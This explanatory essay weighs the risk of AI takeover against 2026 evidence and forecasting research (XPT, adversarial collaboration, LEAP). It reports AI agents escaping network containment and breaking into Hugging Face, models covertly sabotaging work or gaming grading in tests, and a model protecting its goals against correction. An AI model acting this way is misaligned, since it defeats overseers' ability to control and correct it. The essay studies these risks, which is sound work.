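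Training penalised the model for writing certain things, so it wrote them less, without needing any intention to deceive. This would still have misled its overseers, which is why Google doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning. But people who fear a takeover usually have in mind a worse case, in which a system recognises that its aims differ from its makers' and behaves well until they can no longer stop it. The accident shows that one warning sign can disappear, but it doesn't show a system planning this.

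Researchers look for that kind of planning with honeypots, tests that give a model a chance to misbehave. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes a version in which a model works on real internal code and has a chance to tamper with a safeguard, such as the program that monitors its reasoning. A model that was only doing its assigned task would have no reason to tamper with it. Google reports that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it, though in rare cases it tried to game its grading during training.

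A clean result is good news, but its value depends on whether a dangerous model would have misbehaved in the test. If a model with hidden aims would sabotage the monitoring in 80% of such tests, and a harmless model never would, a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 0.2 and should lower our suspicion a lot. If the dangerous model would recognise the test and behave 90% of the time, the ratio is 0.9, and we have learned almost nothing.

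Tests can also make models look worse than they are. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that models committed less sabotage when researchers removed phrases such as "a powerful agentic AI" from their instructions. Those phrases may have prompted the models to act like the AI in a film. A reader of the paper commented that models sometimes behave better and sometimes worse when they suspect a test. In one case, a model concluded that the researchers were testing its ability to deceive and that it ought to pass.

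The same doubt applies to experiments that Anthropic described in 2026, in which models worked on a fictional project at an AI company. Some models secretly altered the work instead of refusing or raising a concern. Several others interfered without permission but told people what they had done. These experiments show that models can sabotage work covertly and sometimes do so in a fictional setting, but they don't measure how often it would happen in a real office.

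There is less evidence of resistance to correction. In October 2026 the safety laboratory Apollo Research found that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions during training would shape future models. It seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted. Apollo warns that the same reasoning could protect bad goals. A model that protects its goals for this reason may be harmless if it is right about what its developers want, but it would be harder to correct if it were wrong.

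The July agents did little to hide what they were doing from OpenAI. They wrote about their break-ins in their reasoning and messages, which investigators later used to reconstruct events. This counts against the idea that current systems are skilled conspirators. The oversight was less reassuring, because the agents' overseers had a written record and didn't understand it for weeks.

### Have people failed to stop it?

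OpenAI's agents first gained unauthorised internet access on 26 May. An internal team noticed some of this activity before the end of the month, but the managers who handled a related outage in early July didn't know how extensive it was. They rebuilt the affected system, and within days the agents had found other ways to reach the internet and each other. A security alert led OpenAI to the cause on 19 July, 54 days after the first unauthorised access and three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion.

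The company then stopped the tests and locked away the research model most responsible. It also paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Under its new rules, if staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity that caused it. The monitoring needs about 20% as much computing power as the activity it checks.

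On 20 September another research model got limited access to the internet despite the new measures. This time OpenAI's monitoring caught it, and the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. A control meant to shut the model down had failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the company's current defences, including a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Output also stops if that system breaks down. But OpenAI concedes it can't guarantee that isolation will hold against more capable models, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* (2026) reports.

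OpenAI also delayed GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because, its head of safety systems said, the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and the company had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour, according to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*.

People have therefore stopped every publicly known incident of this kind, as Richards and colleagues would expect. The improvement between July and September also supports their view. However, an incident that nobody noticed wouldn't be on the list. These agents were also pursuing test scores rather than trying to stay switched on, which made them much easier to stop than the AIs people fear.

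It also helped that the agents ran on OpenAI's own computers. OpenAI expects many other models to reach similar abilities soon, including ones that anyone can download. No company can pause a model once thousands of people have copies of it.

Even a company that can stop may not want to stop alone. At a company meeting, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, talked to staff about possibly agreeing with rivals to pause together, but Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, notes that agreement may be difficult. In December OpenAI called for shared limits that developers could pass only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. It argues that a company holding back on its own can fall behind competitors, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). This argument also suits OpenAI,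 which would benefit if its rivals slowed down too. The proposal leaves open where the first limit should be and how a company would pass the safety check.

In August 2026 the European Union gained powers to inspect AI models before their release and keep them off the market, according to an article published by the office of Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California. Lieu was promoting a bill that would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut their models down. That requirement would help only if someone noticed the problem in time, and in July no one did.

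### How much a year of evidence changes the estimate

Suppose someone at the start of 2026 gave each of the four steps a probability, assuming the earlier steps had happened. The table shows how she might have revised her estimates by December. The percentages are made up, apart from the rise from 50% to 60%, which comes from the likelihood ratio in the earlier example.

| Step | Evidence by December 2026 | January | December |
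|---|---|---|---|
| AI becomes capable enough to take control | Partly observed | 60% | 90% |
| It acts on dangerous unintended aims | Observed, but only in minor forms | 50% | 60% |
| It hides this or resists correction | Partly observed, mostly in tests | 40% | 45% |
| People fail to stop it | Not observed, so still an inference | 40% | 40% |
| All four | Not observed | 4.8% | 9.7% |

Her estimate of the probability of a catastrophe has doubled, so it would be wrong to tell her there is no evidence. She still thinks people will probably avoid one. If she had treated the July break-in as a small catastrophe and concluded that a large one was coming, she would have skipped the steps that nobody has observed.

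A sceptic could accept all of this evidence and the first three revisions, but argue that the autumn pauses show companies will act when their systems misbehave. If he lowered the chance that people fail to stop it from 40% to 20%, his total would be 4.9%, almost the same as her starting estimate. They would disagree about what people will do next, though they agree about what AI systems did in 2026. The sceptic would have a strong reason to raise his estimate above 20% if a system tried to keep its developers from noticing its misbehaviour, or if a company knew about such behaviour and carried on because its rivals had.

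## Weigh forecasters who disagree

Someone who estimates the risk from base rates, steps and recent evidence will find that equally careful people have reached very different estimates. Their forecasts are evidence too, because they may have noticed something she missed. Estimates of 4.9% and 9.7% are close by the standards of this subject. In one study, two groups debated each other for two months and finished with median estimates of 0.12% and 20%.

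### The 2022 tournament

That study grew out of the XPT, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with 169 superforecasters and experts. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, says participants revised their forecasts and written reasons over four stages with the help of teammates. They could earn rewards for accuracy and for arguments that made others more accurate. AI counted as having caused extinction if it left fewer than 5,000 people alive.

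| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe caused by AI: superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Global catastrophe caused by AI: AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI: superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by AI: AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. But the superforecasters did not dismiss the risk. They thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction.

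Few forecasters changed their minds, even among the most active. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people looked for evidence confirming their views once there was little chance of an embarrassing result. They point out that those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones. But this pattern also has a more innocent explanation, since someone who expects the danger to begin when AI surpasses people has no reason to predict anything dramatic before then.

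Some participants also had complaints. In *The Extinction Tournament*, Alexander (2023) quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried than most. McCluskey thought the organisers had spread the debate too thinly over 59 questions. He noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and he couldn't get superforecasters who suspected hype to look closely at recent progress. Another participant, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, recalled a team of about a dozen people, mostly using anonymous usernames, whose feedback often took more than a week to arrive.

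The experts may also have been unusual. Of those who started, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Worry about AI is common among effective altruists, and 42% of the experts had attended one of their meetups, while 9% of the superforecasters had. The experts' 3% may therefore partly reflect who was willing to spend months on such a project.

Some of the gap may have little to do with AI. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. The experts' median estimate for extinction by nuclear war was 0.55%, about seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%. The two groups disagreed most about AI in percentage points, but the ratio between their estimates was almost as large for extinction by nuclear war.

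### Rewarding forecasts that nobody can check

The institute couldn't wait until 2100 to pay participants, so it used a substitute called reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predicted each other's forecasts. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that this can encourage honest work. If two cooks who can't talk to each other must each guess what the other will say a roast weighs, each should probably start by estimating its weight. The paper treats the method as an imperfect stand-in for accuracy, to be trusted only where it performs well against known results.

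In the XPT, the people who best predicted other forecasters' answers gave lower risks. The top-scoring fifth of superforecasters had a median of 0.088% for extinction by AI, and the top-scoring fifth of AI experts, only five people, had a median of 0.24%. This slightly favours the lower estimates. However, the superforecasters scored better than the experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and they were no better at predicting experts. They are a fairly small community whose members have discussed forecasts a lot, so they may simply have known what their colleagues thought. People in a group can predict each other's opinions very well even if they share a mistake.

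### How the near-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* compares the forecasts with what happened. Four of the questions measured AI progress, and both groups had expected much less progress than occurred.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
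|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| A gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on every row, by a factor of about 2 to 4. A single fact, that language models improved unusually fast, probably explains most of all four results. They are therefore probably not independent, and multiplying the factors to get 65 to 1 in the experts' favour would overstate the evidence. The evidence that the experts understood AI progress better is closer to the 2 or 4 that each result gives by itself.

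Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green technology, experts more so. For example, the median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and green technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen.

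Individuals in both groups beat a sample of educated members of the public by a wide margin. But they did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. A rule that predicts no change would also be correct about human extinction every time until an extinction happened.

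The accuracy check also doesn't help us choose between the two groups' views of the distant future, because the correlations between near-term accuracy and estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero. The check was limited to 38 questions about hydrogen, benchmarks and nuclear weapons, so near-term accuracy may still be relevant. The next large batch of answers is due in 2030, and until then neither side can claim that the better forecasters agree with it.

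### Underestimating AI and underestimating the risk

Superforecasters underestimated AI progress, but it doesn't follow that they underestimated the danger from it. As with Carlsmith's premises, faster progress mainly raises the chance that very powerful AI arrives, and a catastrophe also requires other things to go wrong. Alexander, reading the tournament's results by eye, thinks superforecasters already saw roughly an 80% chance of *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across all kinds of tasks, by 2100. Raising that chance to 100% would increase their estimate of extinction risk only from 0.38% to about 0.48%.

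The date of arrival could matter more, since an earlier date leaves more of the century for things to go wrong. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. The median forecast of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among the 78 superforecasters who answered, and from 2% to 6% among the experts. Even this may overstate the effect, because the second question, as Hadshar reports its wording, was about human extinction without naming AI as the cause, and superforecasters had already put extinction from all causes at 1%.

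So a superforecaster who accepts that AI is arriving early has a reason to raise her estimate, perhaps severalfold, but it can still be far below the experts' estimates. The rest of the gap comes from disagreement about how likely catastrophe is if powerful AI arrives, and a test score in 2025 is little evidence of that.

Forecasters kept underestimating AI after the tournament. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In August 2025 Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September of that year. In December 2024,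 the median AI researcher in a survey of more than 1,000 thought AI wouldn't solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

"Almost everyone" is a little too strong. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasts on three other tests were about right or fairly close, and the median was too low by 20 percentage points only on Cybench, a test of hacking. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. AI can clearly improve very quickly on tests before it changes much in the wider world, which is where a catastrophe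 would have to happen.

Superforecasters no longer seem to expect slower AI progress than experts do, although the experts in the latest comparison are not the ones from 2022. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's recurring survey, LEAP, asked when most of its panel would agree that AGI existed. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that both groups gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. If it does, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050.

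### Two months of argument

The people in the tournament may have disagreed because they had never properly heard each other's arguments. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested this in April and May 2023 with an *adversarial collaboration*, a study in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put extinction by AI below 1% in the XPT and given good reasons. They also recruited 11 people who were worried about AI, including safety researchers. To find this second group, they started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

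For eight weeks the two sides read, debated online and met in pairs on video calls, where each person had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median worried participant spent 31. They forecast the chance that by 2100 AI would cause human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. A future in which billions of people live under AI's permanent control would not count, although it would fit most researchers' definition of an existential catastrophe.

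| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Lowest and highest at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% and 2% |
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% | 2.4% and 55% |

The debate caused little of even this small change in estimates. Six of the worried participants lowered theirs, three of them because governments and the public had begun to take the danger seriously after the release of GPT-4. Yet each side could summarise the other's arguments well, which counts against the idea that either side has never heard an intelligent case for the other view.

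The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds about 2100. To show how much a good crux can change a forecast, Rosenberg and colleagues describe a worried person whose estimate starts at 25%. She thinks some reassuring event has a 20% chance of happening, and she would drop to 6.2% if it did and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. Weighted by their chances, the two results must average 25%, because if she expected the answer to lower her estimate on average, she should lower it now.

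One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%. The two sides mostly had different cruxes. Worried people wanted to know how well research on controlling AI's aims would go, while sceptics wanted evidence of lethal technologies or of an AI system actually seeking power. An answer that changed one side's forecast would therefore often leave the other side's unchanged.

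Sceptics said demonstrations would sway them more than theory, so the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face should change their views somewhat. It does not meet the METR crux, though, because OpenAI's agents were trying to get high test scores and did little to avoid being shut down.

The two sides agreed that AI would become very capable. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median worried participant gave 88%. They disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median worried participant answered 2045 and the median sceptic 2450. Sceptics also thought that killing everyone would remain difficult, that fewer AI systems would develop dangerous aims, and that society would respond better to the danger.

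The difficulty of killing the last survivors explains only part of the gap. Sceptics gave a median of 1% for AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, while worried participants gave 32%. When the question covered the next thousand years and a wider set of disasters, including the death of half the population and widespread misery, the medians were 30% and 40%. Many sceptics therefore thought severe harm from AI was quite likely but expected it to take much longer. Some also found their own estimates for 2100 worryingly high, and one called 1% "a high risk".

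These differences reflected two starting points. Sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, while worried participants began from the many species that died out after humans arrived. These are the same reference classes that gave answers of about 0% and about 100% when people applied them without adjustment, so two months of debate had brought the participants back to the problem of choosing between them. Worried participants also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps.

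One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that this happens because people who predict a break with the past have to argue for it, since they can't point to history as people who predict more of the same can. Another reader agreed that this was probably the explanation, but replied that long arguments about the future are still usually wrong, and that this one had failed to persuade people with good forecasting records. But sceptics have less reason to assume slow change than they had in 2023, since that assumption has recently done worse on AI than on any other subject.

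### The risk if progress is slow or rapid

In May and June 2026, LEAP asked its experts how likely AI was to cause a global catastrophe by 2100 under slow and rapid progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute reports a median forecast of 2% for the slow scenario and 10% for the rapid one. In the rapid scenario, the median chance of a catastrophe from any cause was 15%, and the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI.

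Optimists and pessimists disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten people into acting before one killed 10% of humanity, but both reasoned that rapid progress would leave governments and the public less time to adapt. Their agreement is the clearest sign that experts think underestimating progress means underestimating risk to some degree. Someone who considered the two futures equally likely, and no others possible, would put the risk at 6%, then raise it to 10% on learning that progress was rapid.

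To combine 2% and 10% into one estimate, a reader needs to know how likely rapid progress is. In LEAP's first survey, in 2025, experts read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress and predicted what share of the panel would pick each one as the best match at the end of 2030. The average prediction for rapid progress was 23%. The institute reported this as the chance of rapid progress, although it is a forecast of the panel's choices.

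Critics pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A lawyer who is certain that three of 12 jurors will vote to acquit is predicting a 25% share, but she doesn't think her client has a 25% chance of acquittal. The institute accepted the criticism, and according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's report now gives the result as the share of panellists expected to choose the rapid scenario. Critics also objected that even the survey's slowest scenario assumed a good deal of progress.

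The mistake affects any total that combines the 2% and the 10%, but not the two figures themselves. If the chance of rapid progress were 23% and every other future carried the slow scenario's risk, the total risk would be about 3.8%. With a 60% chance of rapid progress, it would be 6.8%. LEAP's experts gave neither total, so a reader who wants one has to use her own view of how fast AI will advance.

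### Agreement among 241 language models

Forecasts ought to be easier to use when forecasters agree, and language models agree more closely about extinction risk from AI than AI researchers do. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Julian Kauk put the most general extinction question from the Grace survey to 241 language models from 33 developers in November 2026. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. Among the 1,321 AI researchers who answered the same question, the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%.

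The models' agreement is weak evidence, because they were trained on much the same text, including reports of what experts think. It is like reading one news agency's story in 241 newspapers. About 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters.

We can estimate how much such agreement is worth. Suppose n forecasters are equally good, and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of r, where 0 means their errors are unrelated and 1 means they always make the same error. Their average is then as reliable as the average of this many independent forecasters:

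n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If r is 0.5, the 241 models are worth about two independent forecasters, and if it is 0.1, about ten. Nobody knows the real correlation, but models trained on similar text and adjusted in similar ways presumably share many errors. Adding more models would hardly help, since even an unlimited number would be worth only two forecasters if r is 0.5.

Kauk found that more expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates, rising from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Simple copying doesn't obviously explain this pattern. The more expensive models may understand the danger better, or just reproduce worried writers more faithfully. Accuracy on other forecasting questions doesn't show which explanation is right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports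 the result in its title, but that test uses short-range questions, and in the XPT short-range accuracy had no clear connection with views about extinction.

Forecasters aren't fully independent either. The 11 worried participants in the adversarial collaboration came largely from one network, and most of the 11 sceptics belonged to the superforecaster community. Both groups said that learning whether their peers had changed their minds would be highly informative. That is reasonable if the peers have found new evidence. But if everyone is waiting to see what the others think, 11 similar estimates may contain little more information than two or three.

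### Averaging 20% and 0.12%

Someone who has to report a single number may want to average the two sides of the adversarial collaboration. The simple (arithmetic) average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%. The other common method is the geometric mean of the odds. A probability of 20% means odds of 0.25, and 0.12% means odds of about 0.0012, so:

√(0.25 × 0.0012) ≈ 0.0173, which is a probability of about 1.7%

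The two methods give results that differ by a factor of six for the same two forecasts. The difference is much smaller when the forecasts are closer together. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers two experts who give 10% and 1%. The simple average is 5.5%, and the geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of about 3.2%.

The simple average is right for someone who believes one of the two groups has the correct probability but has no idea which, like the patient who may have the mild or the dangerous condition.

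The geometric mean of the odds makes more sense if all the forecasters are interpreting the same evidence and each is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, because their errors then roughly cancel out. The method has also done well on questions that now have answers, though few of those questions involved forecasts as far apart as 20% and 0.12%.

The simple average seems more suitable for this dispute, because the two groups disagree about how the world works and aren't just misreading the same evidence. Anyone who reports 1.7% is in effect giving the worried group only an 8% chance of being right, since 8% of 20% plus 92% of 0.12% is about 1.7%. Some people may think 8% is fair, but they should choose that weight deliberately rather than accept it as a by-product of a formula.

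The equal weights behind the 10% are no better justified. The researchers recruited 11 people for each side, but that is no evidence that the sides are equally likely to be right. Someone who gave the worried group a 25% chance of being right would get about 5%.

Each method is also sensitive to a different kind of extreme forecast. This table replaces one median at a time with the most extreme forecast from the same group.

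| Worried forecast | Sceptical forecast | Simple average | Geometric mean of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.12% | 10% | 1.7% |
| 20% | 0.0001% | 10% | 0.05% |
| 55% | 0.12% | 28% | 3.7% |

When a sceptic's forecast goes from very low to extremely low, the simple average hardly changes, but the other method's answer falls by a factor of more than 30. This sensitivity is a serious weakness here because most people probably can't tell 0.12% from 0.0001%. College graduates gave very different answers when the institute asked for odds instead of percentages.

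Using all 22 forecasts doesn't avoid the choice. Their simple average is about 12%, but their median is 2.2%, midway between the highest sceptic's forecast (2%) and the lowest worried participant's (2.4%). In the XPT, the median of many forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but on those questions people's errors partly cancelled out. Here the median falls between two camps, and at least 20 of the 22 people would have rejected it.

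A range with reasons is more useful than any of these averages. A faithful summary of the collaboration might put the risk by 2100 near 0.1% if AI takes centuries to displace people as the main force in the world and killing everyone stays hard, and near 20% if AI displaces people by about 2045, dangerous aims are common and governments respond badly. Readers can then decide which conditions they find more plausible, and whether they know anything about the ones they doubt. The reasons also help readers revise the estimate later. If METR reports in 2028 that an AI system can copy itself and avoid being shut down, readers who know the reasons will recognize a finding that both sides had said would change their minds, while those who remember only the figure of 10% won't know how far to move it.

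## Decide what an uncertain estimate may be used for

A reader who takes the adversarial collaboration seriously might put the risk by 2100 anywhere from 0.1% to 20%. She can use that range for her own decisions, such as whether to change career. It is harder to say whether a government can use it to restrict what other people do. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think it can't, as they argue in their 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. The essay is the strongest scholarly version of the dismissal, partly because it doesn't assume that worried people are ignorant.

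### No reference class and no theory

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government shouldn't limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. Someone who publishes odds for the Kentucky Derby doesn't owe anyone an explanation, because people can ignore the odds, but they can't ignore a law. A government that stops companies from releasing AI models that anyone can download has to justify itself to everyone who would have benefited from those models, and it can't do so by citing a forecaster's 10% estimate unless the forecaster can explain it.

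Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways to explain an estimate of the risk of extinction by AI to a sceptic. One is to count similar cases, as car insurers do. An insurer's estimate might vary by 20% depending on which past drivers it counts, which is good enough for setting prices. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that choosing a reference class takes some judgement even for drivers, but they think extinction by AI is much less like anything in the historical record than a war or the collapse of a state is. Animal extinctions and the industrial revolution don't show whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

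Another way is to calculate from a reliable theory. Astronomers partly do this for asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts and know how much rarer impacts become as their energy rises, so they can estimate how often impacts larger than any they have seen will happen. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how much dust would darken the sky and ruin the world's harvests. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Some researchers have tried to predict how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming it must do as many calculations as a brain. Even if they were right, they wouldn't know whether people would lose control of it.

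That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the XPT, a quarter of the AI experts put extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too small to see on the organisers' graph. The reasons both groups wrote down were mostly speculation that anyone might offer. In one story, an AI cools the Earth because computers run faster in the cold, and accidentally wipes out humanity.

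Calling these estimates "feelings" is unfair to someone like Joseph Carlsmith, who gave a reason for each of his six probabilities, though splitting one guess into six doesn't remove the guesswork. But the wide range of estimates is a serious problem, and Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that it could narrow for bad reasons. Reciprocal scoring rewards people for predicting each other's forecasts, so participants in a future tournament could start from the published medians of the last one.

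Narayanan and Kapoor don't object in principle to assigning a probability to a unique event. They accept extinction forecasts as academic work and accept that they may help companies. They also think forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects can inform policy, because those events happen often enough for us to find out who predicts them well.

They have since built a broader view of AI around this argument and are expanding it into a book due in 2027, as they announced in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). In *AI as Normal Technology*, their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call a catastrophe caused by AI's unintended aims a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the matter. Their example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth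 in 2032, and further measurements then resolved the uncertainty.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the idea that speculative risks deserve a lower priority. For example, while the estimated chance of asteroid YR4 hitting Earth stood at 2%, it was a reason to keep measuring. If no telescope could have seen the asteroid again before 2032, governments would have had to plan using that estimate.

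### Catching a forecaster who overestimates rare events

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's track record can't show whether she overestimates rare events, so it isn't a good reason to trust an extinction estimate she can't explain. Suppose one forecaster puts extinction at 1% and another at one in a million, and the first has the better record. She may have earned that record by forecasting elections and interest rates, and her extinction estimate could still be 10,000 times too high.

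Their argument depends on how forecasters are scored. The *logarithmic score* is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, so a perfect score is 0 and worse scores are more negative. The argument can be illustrated with two hypothetical forecasters who both know the true chance of every event. The perfect forecaster always reports it, while the cautious one never gives a figure below 1%. If an event has a true chance of 0.1%, the perfect forecaster says 0.1% and the cautious one says 1%.

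| | Perfect forecaster's score | Cautious forecaster's score | Perfect forecaster's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event doesn't happen | −0.001 | −0.010 | 0.009 |
| The event happens | −6.9 | −4.6 | −2.3 |

On average, the perfect forecaster gains less than 0.007 on such a question. Narayanan and Kapoor assume that true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, so the two forecasters differ on only 1% of questions. They also assume that each forecaster answers a different set of questions. Under these assumptions, we would need on the order of 100 million questions to have a 95% chance that the perfect forecaster comes out ahead. With the *Brier score*, another common measure, which squares the gap between forecast and outcome, we would need on the order of a trillion.

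These numbers are so large mainly because the forecasters answer different questions, like two students who sit different exams. Luck on the other 99% of questions then hides the small difference in skill. If they answer the same questions, they get identical scores on that 99%, and the luck cancels out. Let ε be the lowest figure the cautious forecaster will give. The perfect forecaster's average lead per question is then about ε² ÷ 4, and the variance of that lead is also about ε² ÷ 4. For a 95% chance of being ahead after N questions, her expected total lead has to be 1.645 standard deviations:

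N × ε² ÷ 4 = 1.645 × √(N × ε² ÷ 4), which gives N ≈ 10.8 ÷ ε²

If ε is 1%, N is about 108,000. The same method gives about 81,000 for the Brier score. Both are far below the original figures but still impractical for an ordinary mix of questions. Asking 108,000 questions would take more than 1,800 tournaments the size of the XPT.

But an organiser who wanted to catch this mistake would choose unlikely events instead of an ordinary mix, and about 1,100 questions would be enough if each had a true chance below 1%. Large overestimates take even fewer questions to catch. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events, such as the bankruptcy of particular companies within a year, and none of them happens. If 1% were right for every event, the chance of that result would be only about 5%. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far when they call systematic overestimates of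 such risks "simply empirically undetectable".

Smaller probabilities remain a problem, since it would take about 30,000 events to show in this way that a 0.01% estimate was too high. The better reason to doubt that a track record can support an estimate of existential risk is that a forecaster who judges bankruptcies well might still overestimate the risk of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor also give this reason, comparing such a forecaster to someone who is good at predicting elections and then announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year.

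They also worry that scoring rules encourage high estimates. A forecaster who gives an event no chance gets an infinitely bad logarithmic score if it happens, so one who is unsure has a reason to stay well above zero. If she thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 4%, for example, she will do best by reporting the average, about 2%. She should also use that average for a decision, as should the patient who doesn't know whether he has the mild or the dangerous condition, so reporting it isn't an exaggeration.

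### If high estimates are unreliable, so are low ones

Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting website Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts. For instance, they recommend policies that would help "even if the risk is negligible", and readers can't tell whether "negligible" means 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a billion.

She imagines two people, one who puts the risk at one in a million and another who puts it at 10%. Both would worry more if a cyberattack using AI shut down the American power grid for a day. The calm person gives that attack a 1% chance and would raise her estimate of the risk to 1 in 1,000 if it happened. The worried person gives it an 80% chance and would raise hers only from 10% to 10.2%. The two therefore expect different things in the near future, which they might not have discovered by arguing about extinction.

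The calm person has contradicted herself. If she has a 1% chance of seeing the attack, and would then put the risk at 1 in 1,000, her overall risk must be at least 1 in 100,000, ten times the one in a million she started with. This contradiction supports Hickman's case, because nobody could have found it if she had only said "extremely unlikely".

Hickman also cites the war in Ukraine. Metaculus's forecast of the chance that Russia would invade rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, 13 days before the invasion, while some commentators still predicted it wouldn't happen. This example is weaker because countries have invaded each other many times, and forecasters soon found out whether they were right. Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that forecasting works for events like that. Hickman gives good reasons for stating a risk as a number, but she doesn't show that anyone's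 number for extinction is accurate enough to justify a law.

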